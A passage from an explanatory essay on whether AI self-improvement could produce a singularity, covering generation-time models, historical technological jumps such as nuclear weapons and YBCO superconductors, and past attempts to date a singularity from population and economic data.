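- the gains in A from all the generations add up to infinity.

The first condition ensures that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and the second ensures that A grows past every finite level over those generations. A singularity requires both.

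Two of Ord's examples show that whether there is a singularity can depend more on how fast generation times shrink than on how much each generation improves. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/n and each generation multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity because the times add up to infinity. In the second, the nth generation adds only 1/n to A, but generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01, which is just fast enough to make their sum finite and produce a singularity. Solomonoff's generation times also have a finite sum, since each generation of computers takes half as long to arrive as the last. Moravec found that a singularity did not require the speed of successive machines to grow exponentially. It was enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first, but not n times as fast.

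Doubling times can't replace generation times here. If each generation takes six months but multiplies A by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, the doubling time falls from six months to three weeks by the fourth generation and keeps falling towards zero. There is still no singularity, because the generations never get shorter.

A continuous model with a delay gives the same result. Li and colleagues assume that improved software takes a fixed time to put to work, so today's research labour depends on the software of some months ago. They prove that any such delay removes the singularity, whatever the value of r. But A still grows very fast. With r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold improvement would become a millionfold one in that time and a trillionfold one after another 6.4 months.

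### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. A round of improvement that only rewrites the program that surrounds an AI model and gives it tools might take seconds. But this affects only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Better training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can last three months or more. Developers could avoid some of that wait by improving a model after its main training, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

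If each generation improves A by a similar percentage and generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, human researchers sustain steady exponential growth. As AI takes over, generation times shrink towards machine speeds and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach the minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, growth levels off as A approaches some ceiling, which could come from physics, the type of hardware or software, or a lack of training data.

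Such a floor would remove the singularity in the worked case. Suppose that each doubling is one generation and that no generation can take less than a month. The first six doublings still take just over 15 months. The seventh would have taken 0.9 months but now takes a full month, as does every later one. At month 19, when A would have been infinite, it has doubled nine times and is about 500 times its starting level. People living through the first 15 months would see the same curve with or without the floor.

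### When the feedback starts before the curve bends

Delays also make it harder to see when the loop has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number that works like the multiplication factor in a nuclear chain reaction, with a critical value of 1. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder research becomes as AI improves.

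When the reproduction number first passes 1, the effects of an improvement grow only very slowly from one development cycle to the next, so the curve looks the same as before. Rapid progress may also come just from more money, people and computers, none of which changes the reproduction number in Burtsev's simplest model. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. As in a chain reaction, the speed also depends on how long each cycle takes, and Burtsev finds that extra research effort cannot remove that limit.

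This is a version of the hidden-threshold account in which nobody monitors the reproduction number. Measuring it would require tracking improvements across several development cycles and probably several companies. Burtsev shows that if companies learn enough from one another, the industry can be above the threshold while each company alone is below it.

### Why a stretch of the curve is not enough

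The first of Ord's two lessons about forecasting is that measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, unless the forecaster already knows the form of the equation. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the whole future relationship between A and its rate of change, and returns that are high now may fall later, or low ones may rise.

Two curves can both double in 4.5 months and then again in 3.43 months, although one grows at a rate proportional to A^1.39 and the other at a rate proportional to a suitably scaled A log A, where A is the curve's current level. Their third doublings take 2.62 and 2.78 months, so after nearly 11 months and an eightfold rise, the second curve is about five days behind. Available measures of AI are much too noisy to detect that difference. The first curve reaches infinity at month 19, when the second has risen only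 about 170-fold.

Rising growth rates may not even be a sign that the curve is heading for a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would grow about 300-fold, with each doubling shorter than the last, but it would never reach infinity however long the pattern continued. Ord still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion, and would also consider evidence on whether returns are rising and how far generation times can fall.

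Yudkowsky and Christiano also could not agree on the vertical axis. The second lesson is that a change of scale on this axis can make shrinking doubling times appear or disappear. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 40 points a year improves in a straight line on the Elo scale, but its odds grow exponentially, by 26% a year. Both descriptions are correct. Similarly, the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line.

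A true singularity is harder to remove, because if A goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, at the same date. But this holds only for measures that go to infinity together, and some popular measures of AI may not. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Ord likens this to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%. Perfect reliability is possible. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task in METR's test, however long, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

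The same doubt applies to efficiency, the usual meaning of A in the feedback equation. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. Ord similarly doubts that unlimited compute would make current systems good at work with no clear way to score the results. An efficiency measure could therefore rise sharply while the abilities people care about rose much less.

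### What remains of the steepening account

If the feedback equation is roughly right and r is above 1, progress speeds up before the singularity, as the steepening account predicts, but the warning is short. In the worked case, observers can first confirm that one doubling was quicker than the last when the second doubling ends at month 7.9, about 11 months before the singularity. Someone who waits for the growth rate to triple has just over six months left. The steepening account predicts a lead time of years, which on these numbers would have to come from the period before full automation.

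That period is outside the simple equation, where AI does either all of the research or none. Tadepalli's model includes a gradual handover, but his conditions concern how growth eventually behaves, not the shape of the curve before then. As long as companies are also adding staff and computers quickly, it is hard to tell how much of any acceleration comes from the loop. Measuring the loop directly would help, and Ord suggests that leading AI companies could be required to report their generation times, particularly for a model's main training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Chan and colleagues also want more reporting, so that outsiders can estimate r.

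A steepening curve is better evidence that progress is getting faster than that it will become infinite. For someone who needs time to prepare, the difference may not matter much, because a 500-fold improvement in 19 months would be overwhelming with or without a singularity. The curve also doesn't have to keep steepening to be dangerous. Ord points out that if automation made AI research run ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Growth would then be exponential again, but at a faster rate. If the change to that rate was quick, there would be no gradual shortening of doubling times to give a warning, and events would look much like those in the sudden-acceleration account.

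## The historical record of jumps in technology

Equations can show what would make progress explode, but we need the historical record to estimate how often technologies have jumped. AI Impacts spent years collecting cases in which a technology seemed to jump ahead of its trend. Its findings put a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are, and the cases show what people could have known beforehand.

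### Finding and measuring jumps

AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of possible jumps in technology by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. Its researchers have not finished looking into about fifty of them. They favoured measures for which they could find data, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the length of bridges and deaths from syphilis.

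As with chess ratings, AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* provides the numbers for a simple example. Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, had to be colder than about 4 K (four degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 K, an average rise of about 0.41 K a year since 1911. In 1987 a ceramic called YBCO reached 93 K. At the old rate, the extra 58 K would have taken about 141 years. It took one, so the jump was 140 years.

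This calculation assumes that the record rises by a fixed amount each year. If it rises by a fixed percentage instead, the same temperatures give a jump of only about 33 years. The researchers had to judge which shape fitted each trend best.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress and traced them to 63 events, since one event can cause jumps on several measures. Many of the trends were so noisy, or had so few data points, that a surprising record didn't mean much. The researchers therefore called a jump robust only if they judged it a clear break from an established trend. Fifteen events produced robust jumps, and ten of those brought more than a century of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten and discusses what might have caused them.

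| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Building in stone on a new scale |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Burst of effort |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New principle, extended to a new distance |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Renewed effort after the first cable failed |
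| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unusual military demand |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Threshold in range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | About 130 | New design theory and strong demand |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram | About 7,000 | New principle and burst of effort |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Threshold in range |
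| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of material |

Several famous inventions are missing from the record of jumps. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend of US deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are too poor to confirm this.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half to twice the power of TNT per kilogram. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 the figure was 5 million, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Most of this jump came from switching from chemical explosives, which rearrange the bonds between atoms, to nuclear weapons, which release the far larger energy stored inside the nucleus. Grace treats the threshold for a chain reaction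 as a separate discontinuity, because it concerns how abruptly a pile of uranium becomes reactive, not how much energy a kilogram contains.

There was also a burst of effort, as the Manhattan Project, which built the bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. One explanation for the jump is that nobody could have built a cheap, weak version first. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* finds this incomplete, because the United States started almost as soon as it realised that a bomb was feasible, rather than saving up for one it had long known how to make. Building a bomb seems to have been worthwhile already when people thought of it.

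Early nuclear weapons did not clearly provide more explosive power per dollar than conventional bombs. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that each additional nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. The lack of a clear improvement fits Christiano's case for gradual progress, but explosive power per dollar would have been a poor guide to the effects of nuclear weapons, which allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city.

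### What physicists foresaw

Scientists had known for decades how much energy atoms might hold. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings, and the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the discussion over the next four decades. In 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons said that radium held 2.5 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. That is within a factor of two of what bombs achieved in 1960, although they did not use radium. Weighing atoms precisely gave another clue. In 1922 Francis Aston pointed out that four hydrogen atoms weigh more than one helium atom, so turning hydrogen into helium must release energy. He calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic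 and back.

These measurements showed how large a jump could be but not when it would come. Nobody could change the rate at which radioactive atoms decayed. Soddy also saw that radioactivity, unlike a chemical explosion, lacked a way for one break-up to set off the next.

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, is famous for dismissing the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. He called it "moonshine" at a meeting in September 1933, but reports of the speech differ. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), *The Times* reported that he called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved such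 hopes to be moonshine. Another account has him adding that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy for commercial use.

Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind. His laboratory had been firing protons at lithium, and though each hit released a lot of energy, so few protons hit anything that the machine used far more energy than it produced. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford privately feared a nuclear weapon and played down the prospect for that reason. In a public talk in 1916, Rutherford had hoped that nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace, which supports Jenkin's view a little. But he also told a friend that he slept soundly, and that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as ours.

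The physicist Leo Szilard read the "moonshine" report in London and saw how it might be wrong. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. By his own account, the idea came to him as he crossed a street. He told two versions of the story, according to the BBC's *A Point of View*, so the date may have been in September or October 1933. He had also read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs. In 1934 he applied for a patent, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

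Szilard had correctly described the kind of threshold that mattered, but he didn't know which element would reach it. His patent relied partly on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test every element, which he thought would cost £2,000, but couldn't raise the money. Around the same time, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium without realising it.

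Physicists recognised fission only at the end of 1938. Badash and colleagues report that it came as a shock even after so much speculation, although scientists quickly saw that it might release atomic energy. Szilard wanted to know how seriously others took the possibility of a chain reaction, and Isidor Rabi asked Fermi. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that Fermi first answered "Nuts!" He explained that he meant a remote possibility, and then that "remote" meant 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. The story comes from Szilard's later recollections, so the exact figure is uncertain. An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the estimate was not necessarily wrong, although people sometimes cite it as a failed forecast because Fermi himself ran the first reactor less than four years later.

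The first bomb exploded about six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Most nuclear physicists had roughly that much useful warning, and many spent the first part of it assuming that any weapon was a task for the next generation. Szilard had an extra five years because he had already thought of the chain reaction, but he knew of no material that could sustain one and could not have said whether the jump would come in five years or never.

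### High-temperature superconductors

Neither theory nor the trend in record temperatures gave much warning of YBCO. Most physicists thought the standard theory of superconductivity, published in 1957, ruled out superconductivity much above 30 K. The record stood at about 23 K from 1973 until 1986, and many researchers thought the field had little left to offer. Someone who extended the trend line from 35 K in 1986 would have expected YBCO's 93 K in about 2127.

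The jump began with a smaller one in 1986, when Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM in Zurich, found superconductivity at about 30 K in an oxide, a kind of material that normally conducts electricity badly. They had been searching for several years, so they at least thought oxides worth trying. In hindsight, there was an earlier sign. Rowell (1991), in *High‐Temperature Superconductivity*, notes that an oxide had first shown superconductivity in 1964, though at too low a temperature to come close to the record.

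Research effort surged after the new principle was discovered. A Tokyo group announced in December 1986 that it had confirmed the result, and Rowell recalls a frenetic year that peaked at a physics meeting in March 1987. By then YBCO had reached 93 K. The first discovery therefore gave anyone who believed it useful warning, but only months ahead. From then on the record temperature rose by an average of about 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times as fast as before.

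### Crossing the Atlantic

Ships crossing the Atlantic had been getting faster by about a fifth of a knot a year when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping in 1919, about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already reach 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the record liner in 1909, but its first flights covered only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Once aeroplanes could fly that far, the Atlantic record jumped because it reflected sixteen years of gains in their speed all at once.

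Only people who looked at nothing but crossing times would have missed the threshold. The width of the ocean was common knowledge, and the *Daily Mail* had offered a prize for a flight across it before the First World War. The invention of the aeroplane itself was harder to foresee, even for its inventors. In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Wright was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, but he is unlikely to have invented a story that made his own judgment look poor. He had made the remark after a disappointing season of glider trials, so it may reflect his mood as much as a considered forecast.

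Anyone could have calculated the critical value for missiles from school physics. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start very fast to go far. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at speed *v* can travel at most *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it must launch at about 5 kilometres a second, which gives an average speed over the ground of about 7,000 knots. In 1945 the fastest aeroplane in the AI Impacts data crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots. Unless aeroplanes became enormously faster, the first missile able to cross would beat the record by a wide margin, as the Soviet R-7 did in 1957. Grace argues that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could plausibly have forecast the jump.

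### A singularity in ship size

The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, though it required no new principle and crossed no obvious threshold. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted an enormous ship and found the money to build one. It was designed for voyages to the Far East but never attracted enough passengers, and its owners eventually sold it for laying telegraph cables. Anyone who knew Brunel's plans could have foreseen such a ship, even though nobody could have predicted it from the usual trend.

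The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends on the curve fitted to past ship sizes. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used British warships as a stand-in. If their growth was exponential, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But a hyperbola fits the warship sizes better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The same hyperbola reaches infinity in the late 1860s.

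By many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern*. Someone who had watched growth in ship size accelerate would have been right to expect very large ships soon, but wrong to expect the acceleration to continue.

### How unusual are these cases?

About a third of the AI Impacts trends had at least one large, robust jump. That share would be far too high an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for trends likely to contain jumps. They describe it as something like an upper limit, although they didn't study every trend over its whole history and may have missed some jumps.

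The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the list, seemed big. If a third of those also passed the AI Impacts test for large and robust jumps, the share would be 8%.

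These numbers depend heavily on one person's judgement. Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and suspected that an interest in discontinuities had led to some false positives. The correction of one third is also a guess. The two projects had eight technologies in common, and AI Impacts found discontinuities in only three of them. Even if every judgement was right, 12 hits in a random sample of 50 are consistent with a true share of about 14% to 37%.

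Another objection is that the list mixes broad fields, such as robotics, with single products, such as condoms, and a broad field has more places where a jump could occur. However, when Sempere split the list into broad and narrow entries, big discontinuities made up 24% of each group. A more basic criticism is that anyone who searches enough records can find some measure that rose smoothly, even if most people were taken by surprise. Progress in European ships, for example, may have looked gradual to a shipbuilder but not to the Aztecs. On this view, the studies should measure whether decision-makers had time to react, which neither does.

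### A base rate, and its limits

Both projects estimate about one large, robust jump per thousand years for a given trend or technology. AI Impacts averages over its trends. Sempere multiplies a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has such a jump by a roughly 1% chance per year if it does. The agreement is partly luck, because some of the AI Impacts trends include millennia with hardly any data, and Sempere's figure includes the guess of one third. Still, 0.1% a year is a reasonable starting point, and it gives any one measure about a 1% chance per decade of a century-sized jump.

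Someone tracking a hundred independent measures would expect to see such a jump about once every ten years. The low rate therefore applies only to a measure chosen in advance, and cannot be used to estimate the chance of a jump in something that later turns out to matter.

The rate is also less reassuring for fast-moving fields. The Washington Monument was only about 6% taller than the previous record, but earlier progress had been so slow that this counted as a jump of more than a century. If AI software doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, a jump of just two years would be a 40-fold improvement, yet neither project would count it as large. AI Impacts found no jumps of even ten years in the two AI trends it studied, chess and image recognition, but its image data covered only two years before the supposed jump. Sempere raised the estimate for AI to a 30% chance of ever having a large,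 robust jump, and 2% a year if it does, but admitted that this adjustment was not principled.

It is hard to test the steepening account against this record. AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only when it could not be predicted from the earlier curve, so a jump that followed a steepening curve would tend to be left out of the data, as happened with the ships. The cases of explosives and superconductors do show that a large jump can come without a steepening headline curve. An irregular trend may be a weaker kind of warning. All ten trends without a consistent linear or exponential shape had jumps, while the twenty with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one.

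The historical record gives some support to Christiano's argument that progress is smoother on whatever people are directly trying to improve. Trends in product features, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Grace leaves open whether greater effort makes a trend smoother.

The two Atlantic crossings are the best evidence for the hidden-threshold account, because the driving quantity and its critical value were both known. Atomic energy fits less well because, although physicists knew how large the jump might be and Szilard knew what kind of reaction would cause it, no measure was climbing towards a known value. No one has counted the thresholds that people named in advance but that led to nothing, so these successes don't show how far to trust the next prediction of this kind.

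Under the sudden-acceleration account, a jump may be the first sign of a faster rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The land speed record, for instance, was rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year until around the time of the first jet-powered cars, when it began rising by 164 miles an hour each year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who have just seen a jump should prepare for more fast progress rather than assume a return to the old rate.

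## Attempts to date a singularity from population and economic data

Individual technologies rarely stay on one curve for long, but world population stayed fairly close to one for most of two thousand years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted a hyperbola to them:

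N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. That decimal year corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026.

On this curve, the percentage growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, and the population doubles each time half the remaining years have passed. The curve's typical error was about 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the figures of his time, and put their own uncertainty at five and a half years. In October 2026, a month before the date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, but only a little over 8 billion were alive when the date arrived.

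### When population left the curve

The table compares the formula with population estimates from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and, for 1999, from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001).

| Year | Formula (millions) | Estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 170 |
| 1000 | 190 | 265 |
| 1500 | 360 | 425 |
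| 1800 | 830 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,480 | 1,625 |
| 1960 | 2,790 | 3,019 |
| 1980 | 3,970 | 4,450 |
| 1990 | 5,030 | 5,333 |
| 1999 | 6,800 | 6,000 |

For more than thirty years after 1960, the forecast seemed to be coming true. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. It fell behind soon afterwards.

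Anyone who compared growth rates could have seen population depart from the formula more than a decade before the totals crossed. The actual rate peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette. In the 1980s it was about 1.8%, when the formula required 2.4%. Doubling times show the same change. The population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two, another 47 to reach four billion, and another 48 to reach eight.

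Von Foerster and his colleagues thought their forecast fairly safe because it went only 4% beyond the period covered by their data. But on their curve, population doubled fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1960, and had to double infinitely many times in the 67 years after that. The first of those doublings came on time, in the early 1990s, but the second, due in 2010, did not happen.

The fit did not determine the date very closely either. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page on a physics website, notes that moving doomsday to about 2100 and raising the exponent to 1.17 also gives a reasonably good fit.

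### More people, more inventors

Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and so work together against nature. A larger population might therefore grow faster instead of running short of food. The economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a model with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. The second is that technology limits how many people the land can feed, so population grows only as fast as technology allows. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size.

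Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. Across 37 periods, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If that relationship had continued, the population would have grown from three billion in 1960 to infinity by about 2023.

A second test compared isolated regions instead of fitting a curve. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which matches their order by land area. The population of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the probability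 of the other four falling in this order by chance at 1 in 24. This supports the mechanism, though there were only four regions and they differed in more than size.

The mechanism later broke down. As incomes rose, people began having fewer children, so better technology no longer produced proportionally more people. Kremer's model allows for this, but his test for a break in 1970 found little evidence of one when he gave longer periods more weight. An unweighted version did find one.

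Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that once growth theory accounts for the fall in birth rates, it can explain both the long acceleration of growth and the last 150 years of steady growth in the richest economies' output per person. On this view, the old acceleration would return only if rising output again led to more inventors.

### Later dates, from markets and world output

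Johansen and Sornette looked for the same kind of curve in population, world output and share prices, including a Dow Jones index extended back to 1790. A plain power law put the singularity in 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow. Adding a wave whose cycles shorten as the date approaches moved the population date to 2056. When they repeated this fit with a few data points added or removed, all eight versions except the one ending in 1970 gave dates within 2052 ± 10. A still more elaborate formula gave 2053 for the Dow.

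They call this agreement remarkable, but the formulas have many adjustable parameters, and they rejected most of the Dow fits because some parameters fell outside a range they considered reasonable. Their range of dates also does not overlap with the one from 1960. Under the Dow formula, the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and in 2026 it was far below 100,000.

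Johansen and Sornette, like Sandberg, interpret the infinity as marking a change of regime. They see the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as an early sign of this change, because friction and limited size smooth out singularities in nature. This makes the idea hard to refute, since both faster and slower growth would support it.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added chance to the model. In simplified form,

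growth rate of y = s y^B + δ + a random shock

where y is world output, s sets the overall speed and δ covers steady influences such as depreciation. Because each shock changes the starting point for later growth, an epidemic in the distant past could delay everything after it by centuries. The model therefore gives a spread of possible dates instead of one. Using data from 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. An economy ten times as large would then grow about 3.5 times as fast.

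In the model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and there is an even chance that growth will reach 30% a year by 2043. The probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69. It is so small because the model assumes that its equation will always hold, which is the main thing in doubt. Roodman regards infinite output as impossible. He suggests that output may still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that growth may destroy something it depends on, such as natural resources.

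Recent growth fits the model poorly. Leaving the shocks aside, a curve with B = 0.55 and 28 years left should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but world output had taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7% a year. A commenter on the forum thread *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that the model leaves out the tendency of slow periods to persist, and that allowing for this would delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years.

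In his defence, Roodman argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In standard models where output feeds back into every input, including technology, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate unless the modeller assumes that some input grows steadily by itself. He also simulated an economy with four inputs (technology, capital, people and skills) from two starting points about 0.3% apart. In one run, the economy barely changed for a very long time and then exploded around 1800, while in the other it sank into permanent poverty. A model of accelerating growth can therefore also contain a hidden threshold.

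### A few growth modes instead of one curve

The economist Robin Hanson read the same history as a series of steady periods. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits world output since two million BC with a few exponential curves. In the simple version, total output is the sum of these curves. In the version he prefers, an old mode x and a new mode y combine as

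output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

A large value of *a* makes the change from one mode to the next sharp, and a value near zero makes it gradual. The fitted value was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, but only 0.094 for the change to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple version | Largest from | Doubling time, preferred version | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
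| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions miss the data by less than 2% on average, while the best hyperbola misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. The closer fit is not surprising, because each version has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has at most three.

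Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. In the preferred version, each new mode cut the doubling time by a factor of roughly 140 to 250, if the growth of animal brains before humans counts as the first mode. Dividing 6.3 years by this factor gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. In a later abstract, Hanson describes this doubling time as "days, not years" and says the evidence only weakly suggests it. The timing is even vaguer, with the next mode due in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on what he assumed to be similar between modes.

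Hanson also worked out what people would see if the new mode first became noticeable in 2041 and took over as gradually as industry did. In 2040 the growth rate would be less than 0.4% above usual, so growth of 4% a year would become at most 4.016%. In 2041 it would be 6% above usual, or about 4.24%. Nobody could spot these changes in ordinary economic statistics. Yet by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Hanson's reading favours the sudden-acceleration account because total output can grow steadily almost until the switch, and even a transition that is gradual by historical standards would be over within years.

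A new growth mode may be detectable early, because it can exist as a small, fast-growing sector long before it affects total output. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Someone who knew that science mattered could have foreseen industrial growth rates, as the hidden-threshold account would predict. But many things grow faster than the economy for a while and nearly all of them eventually slow down, so an observer in 1750 would have needed some reason to single out journals.

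Of these transitions, only the one to farming has historical support as a sharp break. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* places every exception to Christiano's doubling pattern before 3000 BC, around when Hanson's farming mode takes over and long before the industrial revolution. Kremer's data are less clear about the industrial revolution. A test for a break in 1800 finds none in the full record, but can find one if the data stop in 1960.

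In one check, Hanson's estimates of growth speed held up better than his dates. Using only data up to 1900, the preferred version of his model gave almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. This fit underestimated growth over the twentieth century, predicting a 22-fold increase when the actual figure was 37-fold. The preferred version overestimated later growth, implying a rate of about 5.5% a year by 2020, well above the actual rate.

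### How much the ancient data can show

Most of these fits depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Kremer's population figures before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, and those before 10,000 BC come from a single 1960 article. Even for the time of Christ, the estimates differ widely. Johansen and Sornette start from about 300 million people and Kremer from 170 million, while the 1960 formula gives 95 million.

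World output is even less certain. Hanson used a series built by DeLong (1998), as did Johansen and Sornette. For early periods, DeLong estimated income per person from how fast population was growing. The ancient output figures therefore largely restate the population figures, so it is less impressive that the two series point to similar dates. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with genetic estimates, but these supply only two numbers for the period before 10,000 BC, which is nearly all of the two million years his series covers.

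Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that many of the historical population figures come from statistical models, whose smoothing could hide sudden changes or create regular waves. Kremer argues that any such bias probably works against his hypothesis, because his main source assumed that populations level off after each major invention. That assumption would instead favour Hanson's account of growth in steps.

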